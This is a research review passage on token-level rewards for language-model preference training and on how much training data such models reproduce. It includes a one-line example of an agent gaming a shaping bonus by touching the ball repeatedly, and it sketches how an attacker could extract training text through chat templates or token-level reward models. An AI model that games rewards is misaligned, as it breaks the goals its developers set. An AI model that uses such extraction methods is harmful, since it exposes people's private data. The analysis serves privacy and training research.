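The most direct source of detailed rewards is human feedback. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) trained several reward models on such feedback, each to detect one category of error, and combined their scores into frequent rewards. On two text-generation tasks, this gave better results than a single score for the whole response. But labels this detailed are expensive, and Chen, Yang and colleagues consider them impractical at scale in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for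 Token-Level Reward Models* (2025). Some developers have another language model supply the detailed feedback instead.

Another approach needs only ordinary labels on whole responses and uses a model to divide the credit within each response. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) splits the reward model's final score according to how much attention the network gives each token. *SCAR* (2025) argues that attention is only a rough guide to importance and instead uses Shapley values from game theory, which credit each segment of text with its marginal contribution to the score. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) derives credit from the reward model's gradients. It also describes another method, RED, which scores every partial response and credits each token with the change it makes to the score.

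The third source is a model trained with DPO, whose implicit reward for a response is already a sum of token scores. Each token's score is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the DPO model to its probability under the reference model. In the toy pair, c scores 0.07 and d scores -0.14, while A and B score zero because their probabilities didn't change.

### DPO's log-ratios as token rewards

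DPO's original derivation treats a whole response as one action, so it doesn't explain why a single token's log-ratio is meaningful. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) provides that explanation. It assumes that each token has an unknown reward $r(s_t, y_t)$, where the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to each response's total reward.

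Let $V^*(s_t)$ be the value of a partial response, meaning the reward that the best policy can expect from that point on, after the KL penalty. The best policy favours a token if its own reward is high or if it leads to a more valuable state:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\exp\Big(\frac{r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Taking logarithms gives the token's score:

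$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Along a complete response the intermediate values cancel, and the value at the end is zero because no reward remains:

$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t, y_t) - V^*(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two responses, leaving DPO's ordinary loss. A token's log-ratio is its own reward plus the change it makes to the response's expected future reward. This is useful for credit assignment because a token can score well by making a good ending more likely.

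The result describes the best policy, and a trained DPO model may not be close to it. DPO's loss depends only on the total reward for each response, not on how that total is divided among the tokens. In the toy pair, training could have produced the same loss by changing the probabilities of A and B and leaving those of c and d unchanged. Preferences over every possible response would determine the division, because the probabilities of whole responses determine those of their tokens, but a real dataset leaves it largely undetermined.

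DPO's token scores are accurate in some examples and not in others. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, then altered a correct summary so that a job offer of $38,000 became $250,000 and an entry-level position became a management one. The token scores singled out both errors and changed little elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that, on a school-level maths problem, a DPO model gave large rewards to line breaks but not to the key numbers. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also shows an example in which DPO's scores are imprecise. These examples don't establish how often the scores are right.

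A less direct test used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step to find a response that is likely as a whole. Under the theory, searching for likely text with a DPO model is also a search for high reward. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10% to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell, which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues take as a sign of over-optimisation. The scores seem useful for guiding a limited search, but unreliable for a more thorough one.

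### When dense rewards change the best policy

Intermediate rewards can make learning easier, but they can also change what the model learns. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball. It might learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

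$$r'(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

This is called potential-based shaping, and it leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any choice of potential. Apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, no other bonus for moving between states is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the task.

In tasks that end, such as writing a response, the potential must also be zero at the end, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. This leftover can favour some endings over others, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that this can alter the optimal policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement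 Learning* (2026) gives a more general condition that allows a leftover if it doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

For language models the rule becomes simple. The state contains all the text so far, so any set of token bonuses is a change in some potential, namely the running total of the bonuses. With a discount factor of 1, dense rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they add the same amount to every complete response to a prompt. If they add an amount $G(x, y)$ that varies between responses, the policy that best meets the KL-penalised goal becomes proportional to

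$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{r(x, y) + G(x, y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose a prompt asks for 7 × 8 and the policy can write one of two three-token answers, "It's 56." or "It's 54." The reward model gives the first answer a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. A good potential might be 0.5 after "It's", 0.9 after "56" and 0.1 after "54". A bad one might be 0.5, 0.1 and 1.5 after the same tokens. Both potentials are zero at the prompt.

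| Rewards | Answer | "It's" | Number | Full stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 56 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Final score only | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good potential, zero at the end | 56 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Good potential, zero at the end | 54 | 0.5 | -0.4 | -0.1 | 0 |
| Bad potential, zero at the end | 56 | 0.5 | -0.4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Bad potential, zero at the end | 54 | 0.5 | 1.0 | -1.5 | 0 |
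| Bad potential, not removed at the end | 56 | 0.5 | -0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Bad potential, not removed at the end | 54 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The good potential rewards or penalises the number as soon as the policy writes it. The bad potential initially rewards the wrong number but cancels that bonus at the full stop, so the totals stay the same. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds in favour of 56 by about 22,000 under the first three schemes, but under the last scheme it multiplies the odds in favour of 54 by about 55.

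*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies the safe version to conversations and trains with PPO. The reward for each turn before the last is the change in potential, and the reward for the final turn is the outcome reward minus the rewards already given.

The theorem concerns the optimal policy, not what a model learns in limited time. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates include the potential. The proof doesn't cover PPO with a neural network, but the result suggests why shaping could help there. A good potential gives PPO information that its value network would otherwise have to learn, though a bad one misleads it at the start.

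### Token scores in PPO

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), from Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, uses a DPO model to score tokens for PPO. The developer first trains a DPO model on the preference pairs and freezes it. Training then draws prompts from the same dataset, discards the stored responses and has the current policy write a new response to each prompt. Every token of the new response earns the reward

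$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

The first term is the DPO model's score, and the second is PPO's usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The last token's reward also includes $\beta_3$ times the score from an ordinary reward model. PPO then updates the policy, and the cycle repeats.

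Zhong and colleagues include the ordinary reward model to prevent extremely short or long responses. Very short responses could arise because the DPO term is negative on average on text that the reference model writes, so each extra token tends to lower the total reward. The term becomes positive on average on text that the DPO model would write, which could lead to very long responses because extra tokens then tend to raise the total.

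They tested RTO on a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B with the UltraFeedback data. Plain PPO used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and RTO used one with 1 billion alongside the DPO model. The table gives win rates adjusted for response length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
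| Starting model | 13.22 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| TDPO | 20.13 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | 25.46 | 14.5 |
| PPO | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO, DPO scores paid at the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO, DPO scores paid at the last token | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| PPO with DPO scores as pure shaping | 27.52 | 19.2 |

The last four rows separate the timing of the rewards from their total. Moving the DPO scores to the ends of sentences or to the last token leaves each response's total the same, so all three versions of RTO have the same best policy. Their results still differed widely, which means PPO learned better when the feedback came sooner.

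The pure-shaping version gives each token its DPO score as a reward, then subtracts the sum of those scores at the last token, so the total equals the ordinary reward model's score. It still performed about as well as RTO. The DPO model therefore seems to have helped mainly by dividing credit among tokens, rather than by scoring whole responses more accurately.

RTO also matched PPO's final performance with about an eighth of the data, and it kept improving with more data after PPO levelled off. Zhong and colleagues offer a theoretical reason, supported by a proof. With a two-token vocabulary and three-token responses, a learner given only whole-response scores must try all eight possible responses to be sure of finding the best. If each token's reward is the log-probability that an ideal policy gives it, and that policy produces its most likely response at least half the time, four tries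 are enough. Real token scores are much less reliable than this, so the proof shows why token-level rewards can help, but not by how much.

### A separate model for token rewards

A DPO model uses the same probabilities to generate text and to score it. Chen and colleagues argue that these roles conflict, because a token can be very likely and still be wrong. Their alternative, Q-RM, is a separate network that gives each token a score $Z(s_t, y_t)$ and does not generate text.

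Q-RM learns from ordinary preference pairs. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with each response's reward set to the average of its token scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\bar Z(y_w) - \bar Z(y_l)\big) - m\Big)$$

Here $\bar Z$ is the average over a response and $m$ is a fixed margin, which they set to 2. They show that, for an ideal model that is nearly certain of every token, differences in these scores match differences in expected future reward. PPO can then subtract its value network's prediction and the KL penalty from each token's score and use the result directly as the advantage. Since the scores replace the final reward instead of redistributing it, the shaping theorem does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same when the scores are wrong.

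In the maths experiments, the policy had three billion parameters and the reward models had 70 billion. The preference pairs consisted of correct and incorrect solutions written by nine language models. The table gives the share of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Training method | GSM8K (school-level maths) | MATH (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.08% | 27.57% |
| DPO | 68.16% | 29.80% |
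| PPO, whole-response reward model | 66.26% | 27.22% |
| PPO, DPO log-ratios as token rewards | 68.67% | 27.39% |
| RLOO, whole-response reward model | 68.99% | 31.51% |
| PPO, Q-RM | 72.23% | 32.95% |

Q-RM scored 5.85 points higher on average than PPO with a whole-response reward model, but that baseline was weak, since it did slightly worse than the starting model on MATH. RLOO, which compares several responses to the same prompt, also used whole-response scores and came within 2.3 points of Q-RM on average. Better use of whole-response rewards may therefore achieve much of the apparent gain from token-level rewards.

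The differences in learning speed were larger. On GSM8K, PPO with Q-RM needed only about a twelfth as many samples to reach the same accuracy as PPO with a whole-response reward model. On MATH, it was about 11 times as sample-efficient as PPO with a reward model trained on human labels for each step of a solution, and it reached a higher peak accuracy (31.6% against 28.2%).

On general instructions, Q-RM's advantage depended on the training algorithm. With PPO, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.05%, between those of DPO log-ratios (25.76%) and an earlier token-level reward model (26.46%). With REINFORCE, Q-RM reached 27.07%, higher than a whole-response reward model (26.53%) and the best of the other token-level rewards (25.44%).

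Q-RM was worse than both the whole-response model and the DPO model at picking the better of two complete responses, even though it trained better policies on GSM8K. A reward model's accuracy on pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well it divides credit among tokens, and probably also to how much it has memorised about individual tokens.

### Token weights in the DPO loss

Token scores can also guide training on stored responses. TGDPO, from Zhu and colleagues, trains an ordinary DPO model first and uses it to compute a score $\hat r_t$ for every token in the preference data, again $\beta$ times the log-ratio. It then trains a new policy with a weighted version of DPO's loss:

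$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TGDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t \beta\, w^w_t\, \ell_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \sum_t \beta\, w^l_t\, \ell_\theta(y_{l,t})\Big)\Big]$$

$$w^w_t = 1 + \alpha\, \hat r_t, \qquad w^l_t = 1 - \alpha\, \hat r_t$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the log of the ratio of a token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference model, and $\alpha$ sets how much the weights vary. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives DPO. A chosen token that the first model made more likely gets extra weight, as does a rejected token that it made less likely. In the toy pair with $\alpha$ at 0.5, the weight is 1.03 for c and 1.07 for d. A chosen token with a negative score gets a weight below 1. If that weight is positive, training still pushes the token's probability up, but less strongly, although Zhu and colleagues write that training gradually lowers it.

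To derive the loss, they split PPO's objective into a separate problem for each token and multiply $\beta$ in each problem by the token's weight. As in TDPO, this leaves partition functions that don't cancel between the two responses. They drop these terms, arguing that they don't depend on the policy and so can't change which policy best fits a given pair. That is true for a single pair, but across a dataset the dropped terms would affect how much each pair counts, so the simplified loss may favour a different policy overall.

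In practice, TGDPO did better than DPO in 11 of 12 comparisons, covering four combinations of model and data and three benchmarks. The gains ranged from 1.7 to 7.5 points, and the one loss was 1.3 points. Zhu and colleagues also trained each method until its loss stopped falling:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PairRM data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.6% | 21.4% |
| DPO, best settings | 41.7% | 30.4% |
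| DPO, trained to convergence | 30.7% | 17.9% |
| TGDPO, trained to convergence | 43.9% | 34.3% |

The weights may not explain all of this, and some other part of the training set-up may have contributed. In the main setting, with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and a first model trained with $\beta$ at 0.01, a chosen token that the first model made 100 times as likely gets a weight of only 1.02. Yet raising $\alpha$ to 2 cut the time to convergence from a full pass over the data to 50 steps, a large effect for weights that are mostly close to 1.

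Huang and colleagues instead set the weights by comparing the model's uncertainty about each token under the full instruction with its uncertainty when some requirements are removed. *CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) takes the weights from a larger teacher model and transfers them to a student model that splits text into tokens differently.

The simplest rule compares the two responses. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models that talk with autistic children from agreeing with the children's mistakes. They built 912 preference pairs in which one response is a light edit of the other, then gave the edited tokens of the rejected response more weight and the shared tokens less. A human expert judged that the resulting models avoided this in 89% to 93% of test cases, compared with 80% to 88% for DPO.

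### Predicting what leaks

As with TDPO, nobody appears to have tested these methods for leakage, so these predictions are inferences from how they train.

With token-level rewards, PPO gets 100 scores for a 100-token response instead of one. The extra scores can transmit more of what the reward model has memorised, but they still apply only to text that the policy wrote. If the scores come from a separate reward model such as Q-RM, leakage is therefore probably somewhat higher than in PPO with a single score, but it should still be closer to that level than to DPO's.

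The risk is greater when a DPO model supplies the rewards, because that model trained directly on the stored responses. Under RTO's reward, the ideal policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^{\beta_1/\beta_2}\exp\Big(\frac{\beta_3\, r_\phi(x, y)}{\beta_2}\Big)$$

If $\beta_1$ equals $\beta_2$ and the developer leaves out the ordinary reward model, the policy that PPO trains towards is exactly the DPO policy, including everything it memorised. The stored responses never enter PPO's loss, but PPO is then training its policy to imitate a model that learned from them.

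Dense rewards could also make the policy more likely to generate that memorised text. The policy will almost never sample a long memorised response in full, but it may well sample the first few tokens. If DPO training made those tokens more likely, the policy receives an immediate reward for each one and becomes more likely to produce the same opening again.

Several things make this less likely. Zhong and colleagues recommend a small $\beta_1$, and the policy in their experiments generates one response per prompt in each batch. DPO also often lowers the probability of chosen responses, and the token rewards would then steer the policy away from the stored wording. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards can be inaccurate for paraphrases, so a DPO model may give unreliable scores once the policy's text differs from the stored version.

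Pure-shaping PPO looks safer than RTO because it subtracts the DPO scores at the last token, which removes the DPO model from the ideal policy. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, this reduced quality little or not at all. The scores can still influence a policy that has not reached the ideal, so some leakage could remain.

Weighted DPO trains on the stored text, so it should leak about as much as DPO does. TGDPO puts extra weight on the tokens that the first DPO model changed most, which could include names or diagnoses that it memorised. TGDPO also converges quickly. Fewer training steps usually mean less memorisation, but a lower loss means wider margins on the training pairs, which may make them easier to detect.

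Lai and colleagues' weights may unintentionally raise the probability of text that both responses share. When two responses begin with the same words, DPO's upward and downward pushes on the probability of those words cancel exactly. Reducing only the downward push leaves a net upward push, much like supervised fine-tuning on the shared opening. If that opening repeats a user's private details, the model could become more likely to reproduce them. Giving shared tokens the same reduced weight in both responses would restore the cancellation.

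Releasing a token-level reward model could be riskier than releasing an ordinary one. An ordinary reward model scores only whole responses, so an attacker trying to recover an unknown response has to search among complete texts. With token-level scores, the attacker can try each possible next token, keep the best and move on. For a 100-token response and a vocabulary of 128,000, that takes about 13 million scores instead of $10^{510}$. The search would usually find high-scoring text whether or not it was in the training data, so it would expose a training response only where the reward model had memorised the wording.

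Human labels on individual spans also create a privacy problem, because they record which statements an annotator objected to and could reveal much more about that person than an ordinary preference label does.

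## How often trained models reproduce preference data

The predictions about leakage so far come from how each loss works. Pappu and colleagues tested some of them by training code-completion models and counting how often the models reproduced their training examples. They used the same examples for ordinary fine-tuning, for a reward model that then guided reinforcement learning, and for IPO, which trains directly on the compared responses. Models trained with IPO reproduced far more of the code than models trained through a reward model, but hardly any more of the planted personal data.

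### Planted data in synthetic programs

Google's Gemini Ultra model wrote 6,554 Python programs for about 160 cryptographic tasks, such as encrypting a message or checking a certificate. The programs use a made-up library, `legitimate_crypto`, so the models could not have learned it from public code in earlier training.

In 2,992 of the programs, one line opens a file. Pappu and colleagues gave 1,489 of these an invented, personal-looking file path, such as `/User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX`, and labelled them as good completions. They kept the original paths in the other 1,503 and labelled them as bad. From each of the remaining programs, about 3,500, they removed one random line and labelled that line as good.

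In each test, the model received the code before and after a gap and wrote 64 tokens. Its score was the smallest edit distance found by sliding the target along the output. In one case, the model wrote the missing line correctly and then added several more lines. The distance was 0.82 without sliding the target and 0 with sliding. An example counted as memorised if the smallest distance met the 0.1 threshold and the control model did not reproduce the example.

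Pappu and colleagues say the test on removed lines measures full-example memorisation, although the model only has to supply one line. An attacker could run the test only if they already had the rest of the program.

| Training route | Model | Removed lines | Planted paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the examples | Gemini Nano-1 (1.8B) | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 (1.8B) | 0.9% | 0% |
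| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

Of roughly 3,500 removed lines, the policy trained through a reward model reproduced about 30, while the smaller IPO model reproduced about 640, or about twenty times as many. IPO's rate is close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

IPO's reproduction rate for planted paths is much closer to that of the reward-model route. Even its 0.6% rate may not reflect memory of particular examples. There were only 100 different paths, so a model that had only learned to write the same path whenever a program opens a file would be right about 1% of the time.

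### How much the comparison shows

The difference between lines and paths may be partly because many of the lines were predictable. The dataset has about 40 programs per task, all written around the same invented library. After training on thousands of them, a model might correctly fill a gap in a program that wasn't in its training data. The control model can't screen out these cases because it wasn't trained on programs that use the library. A strict test of counterfactual memorisation would use a control trained on all the synthetic programs except the one being tested.

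The planted paths largely avoid this problem because the researchers assigned them at random, and nothing else in a program indicates which path it received. This makes them better evidence of how well a model remembers individual examples, and IPO and the reward-model route barely differ on them. The true gap in memorisation could therefore be well below twentyfold, though some of the lines IPO reproduced may still have been memorised.

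*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a useful check, which is to measure how often the same model reproduces comparable passages from outside its training data. Pappu and colleagues instead compare different models on the same text. Cooper and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 on ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages. It reproduced 7.54% of the endings it had trained on, and unseen endings at about 24% of that rate, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. The equivalent for the code experiment would be to generate extra programs for the same tasks, keep them out of training, and count how many of their missing lines the IPO model fills in.

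It is also unclear what data the IPO models trained on. IPO needs a rejected response for every chosen one, but the removed lines are all labelled good, and the appendix on IPO doesn't explain how the researchers built the pairs. They may have used the same method as for their public code data, where they took a random segment from another program as the bad completion.

That choice could matter a lot. If the rejected line has nothing to do with the gap, making it less likely should have little effect on the chosen line, which can then become more likely and easier to reproduce. The path pairs may instead have set a planted path against the original path in the same program. Those responses would be fairly similar, and Razin and colleagues found that training on similar responses can make the chosen one less likely. This could be another reason for IPO's low rate on paths. Real preference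 pairs usually contain two plausible answers to the same prompt, so they may behave more like the path pairs.

The reward model learned from single completions labelled good or bad, so it did not train on pairs either. For the removed lines, its training data contained only good completions. The model was small, with 220 million parameters.

The models and training settings also differ. The reinforcement-learning policy started from a version of Gemini Nano-1 that had been trained on 14 billion tokens of code and then on 100,000 public programs, while the IPO runs used Gemma. Pappu and colleagues list learning rates, epochs and benchmark scores for their fine-tuned and reinforcement-learning models but not for the IPO ones, so readers can't tell whether the two methods produced equally good models or whether one changed its model more.

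The fine-tuned model probably memorised more than a carefully trained one would. Its learning rate was more than 1,000 times the one used for reinforcement learning, and it solved 51% of single-line completion problems, compared with 71% for the control. Another model, trained on the same synthetic programs and for as many epochs (18) but with different public code, memorised only 9% of the removed lines.

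The 0.9% for the reward-model route could also be low because training barely changed the policy. The control is the model from which reinforcement learning started, so a policy that stayed very close to it would fill the gaps in the same way, and nothing would count as memorised. Pappu and colleagues report benchmark scores for two versions of the policy, and one scored almost the same as the starting model.

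A further run gives stronger evidence against memorisation, at least of the file paths. The researchers trained a reward model only on the file-opening programs, used a weak KL penalty and ran reinforcement learning for 177 epochs. The policy's score on multi-line completion fell from 41.5% to 28.2%, so training had clearly changed it, but they still found no demonstrable memorisation.

Policies trained through a reward model also memorised little of the preference data when the models were larger and the data was different. When the researchers switched to a reward model with 1.8 billion parameters and used the larger Gemini Pro as the policy, very few examples met the memorisation criterion, whether they came from the synthetic programs, a public code dataset or Anthropic's HH conversations. The HH test was less demanding because the policy trained on prompts from a different dataset, so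 it had little opportunity to learn which response belonged to which HH prompt.

Pappu and colleagues ran IPO only on the synthetic code and did not test DPO. DPO's loss keeps rewarding a wider margin after the margin has reached IPO's target, so DPO may well memorise more than IPO under the same settings. The experiment is decent evidence that models trained directly on preference data reproduce more of it, but a developer shouldn't expect the same twentyfold difference from DPO on conversations.

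### What reinforcement learning leaves in place

Even if little preference data leaks through the reward model, the policy may already have memorised it, for example during fine-tuning on the chosen responses. To measure how much of this memorisation survives reinforcement learning, Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the synthetic programs, then ran reinforcement learning on other code with a reward model that wasn't trained on those programs. They repeated this with three values of the KL coefficient, which corresponds to $\beta$ in the shared training goal.

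| Stage | Planted paths reproduced | Single-line completion score |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 54.8% | 50.7% |
| After reinforcement learning, coefficient 0.5 | 54.8% | 51.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, coefficient 0.1 | 46.8% | 43.1% |
| After reinforcement learning, coefficient 0.005 | 12.6% | 21.7% |

With a weak penalty, the model stopped reproducing most of the planted paths, but its ability to complete code also fell by more than half. At least some of the apparent forgetting is therefore due to general damage to the model, so weakening the penalty looks like a poor way to protect data.

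Fine-tuning had made the model memorise 319 of the removed lines, and between 43% and 47% of these were still memorised after reinforcement learning, whatever the penalty. Pappu and colleagues write that memorised examples remain memorised in the majority of cases. This is true of the paths under the two stronger penalties, but not of the removed lines.

Reinforcement learning can also make the policy memorise some of its prompts. To measure this, Pappu and colleagues took prompts of at least 100 tokens, gave the trained policy 50 tokens from each and checked whether it wrote the next 50. Even after 70 epochs with the weakest penalty, the policy had memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts. Ivison and colleagues trained for only one epoch. Weaker penalties led to more memorisation, and a tenfold higher learning rate nearly doubled it. Gemini Pro memorised somewhat more, but still less than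 1% of the prompts on all three datasets tested.

### Matching by wording and by meaning

An edit-distance threshold misses cases where a model reproduces the substance of an example in different words. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that such thresholds miss most of the leakage. They gave a model only the opening of its chat template, the special formatting that marks where a user's message begins. Developers usually introduce this formatting in the later stages of training, so a model prompted with it tends to produce text resembling the data from those stages.

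They applied this to the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose developers have published its training data. For each generated text, they looked for the closest training example in two ways. The first was string similarity, with a threshold of 0.9, which corresponds to Pappu and colleagues' edit distance of 0.1. The second used an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors, with a threshold of 0.95. String similarity found almost no reproduced training data, and embeddings found at least ten times as much, by a conservative estimate.

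OLMo 2 was trained on 939,000 fine-tuning examples and then on 378,000 preference pairs with DPO, but Barbero and colleagues searched only the fine-tuning examples. Their result shows how much the choice of memorisation measure matters, but not how much of the DPO data the model would reproduce.

String matching clearly fails in some cases. In one, the model reproduced a question about a bank loan almost word for word but left out the answer options and the working. The embedding score was 0.97, but the string score was only 0.43, partly because the string comparison covered the whole example. Comparing the questions alone, in the way that Pappu and colleagues slide a target along the output, would have come much closer to a match.

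Other matches are less clearly memorisation. In one, the model wrote about a girl who was 54 inches tall and had a brother, while the girl in the training example was 55 inches tall and had a sister. In another, both texts listed equations to solve in the same layout, but the equations were different. Both matches scored 0.95. The model had evidently learned the templates, but may have done so from hundreds of similar exercises.

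Whether a match like this counts as a leak depends on what the developer wants to protect. Barbero and colleagues are concerned with the commercial value of training data, and a maths exercise with new numbers is about as useful for training as the original. They fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples, after another model had filtered and processed them. On most of eight benchmarks, it performed about as well as a model trained on the real data, though it was clearly worse at following instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). This shows that the extracted data is useful, but text from a capable model can be good training data even if the model hasn't memorised anything.

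For private data, changing a number or name may remove the part that needed protection. If a model trained on a text about a 35-year-old engineer with Parkinson's disease writes about a 40-year-old teacher with diabetes, the two texts could have very similar embeddings even though the engineer's details have not leaked. A paraphrase that kept the age, job and diagnosis would be a serious leak, but string matching could miss it. A better test for preference data would look for the identifying details, which the planted paths make possible.

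Embedding scores also need a baseline. When Barbero and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 with only an end-of-text marker, the average score of the best match was already 0.857. Adding the chat template raised it to 0.892. They did not check how often the model's output comes equally close to similar examples it never trained on, so a high score could reflect a shared subject and style. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) similarly cautions that its own embedding measure can't by itself separate leaked information from legitimate similarity.

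The same paper gives a reason not to rely on exact matches alone. In its experiments, mildly adjusting a model's internal activations to suppress memorised text reduced exact reproduction, but the share of outputs that were similar in meaning without being exact copies rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Reinforcement learning through a reward model might similarly teach a policy the substance of the chosen responses without their wording. Pappu and colleagues' edit-distance test wouldn't detect this, so the gap between IPO and the reward-model route might be smaller if measured by meaning.

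Barbero and colleagues' method of generating text also favours material that is common in the training data. They found that OLMo 2 was more likely to reproduce examples that appear in many versions or resemble text from earlier training. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, found a similar pattern in models without preference training. In three of four combinations of model and dataset, sampling with no prompt or a single common word reproduced about as much training text as prompting with the start of a training document, or more. Most of the reproduced text was duplicated licences, code and templates. A user's one-off medical question is probably among the texts this kind of sampling is least likely to find.

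When Barmina and colleagues prompted models with everyday sentences, at most 0.03% of outputs were complete matches of 50 tokens or more, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% when they used the start of a training document. Pappu and colleagues' tests give the model even more context, the code on both sides of the gap, so their percentages are better read as what a well-informed attacker could extract than as what users would normally see.

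### Prompts that reappear after PPO

Barbero and colleagues also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on maths and reasoning problems. They gave it the opening of its prompt template, which ends just before the problem appears, and sampled 100,000 outputs. The model usually wrote a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. Some of the questions matched the PPO training set word for word, including one about dividing a polynomial.

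This is surprising because PPO's loss covers only the policy's responses, not the prompts. Barbero and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they describe as speculative. A training step on the response $y$ changes weights that also determine the probability of the prompt $x$. For a small step of size $\eta$ that makes the response more likely,

$$\log \pi_{\theta'}(x) \approx \log \pi_\theta(x) + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)$$

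where $\theta'$ stands for the weights after the step. The prompt becomes more likely whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction.

This derivation is for supervised fine-tuning, but the same reasoning applies when PPO reinforces a response with a positive advantage. The gradients can also line up simply because the response repeats the prompt. In the polynomial example, the model's solution begins by restating the problem, so when PPO rewards a solution like that, it directly reinforces the wording of the question. A chat assistant that repeats a user's circumstances before giving advice could memorise them in the same way, although nobody appears to have tested this.

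Barbero and colleagues also found that many training questions were more probable under Open-Reasoner-Zero than under Qwen 2.5, the model from which it started. In some cases the probability rose from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. If those figures apply to text sampled after the template, an attacker would have needed about 100 billion attempts to see such a question once before PPO, and about 100,000 afterwards.

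A rise this large still doesn't prove that the model memorised the question. PPO may have made all maths problems more likely after the template, including ones not used in training. Barbero and colleagues did not measure this, but they could easily have compared the results with those for similar questions from outside the training set. Cooper and colleagues' results show why such a comparison matters more than the size of the probability. For 50-token passages from books, they found that a probability as low as $10^{-27}$ could be evidence of memorisation in Llama 3.1 70B, because the model gave comparable unseen passages even lower probabilities.

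The exact copies are stronger evidence that the model has memorised those questions, but it may not have memorised all of them during PPO. Maths problems often circulate online, and some of these could have been in Qwen 2.5's original training data. In that case, PPO would have made the model more likely to reproduce questions it had already memorised.

Open-Reasoner-Zero also provides little evidence about preference pairs, because it used none. Its rewards came from checking the final answer to each problem, without a reward model trained on people's choices. The result therefore concerns prompts and doesn't contradict the finding that models trained with a reward model rarely reproduce the chosen responses used to train that reward model.

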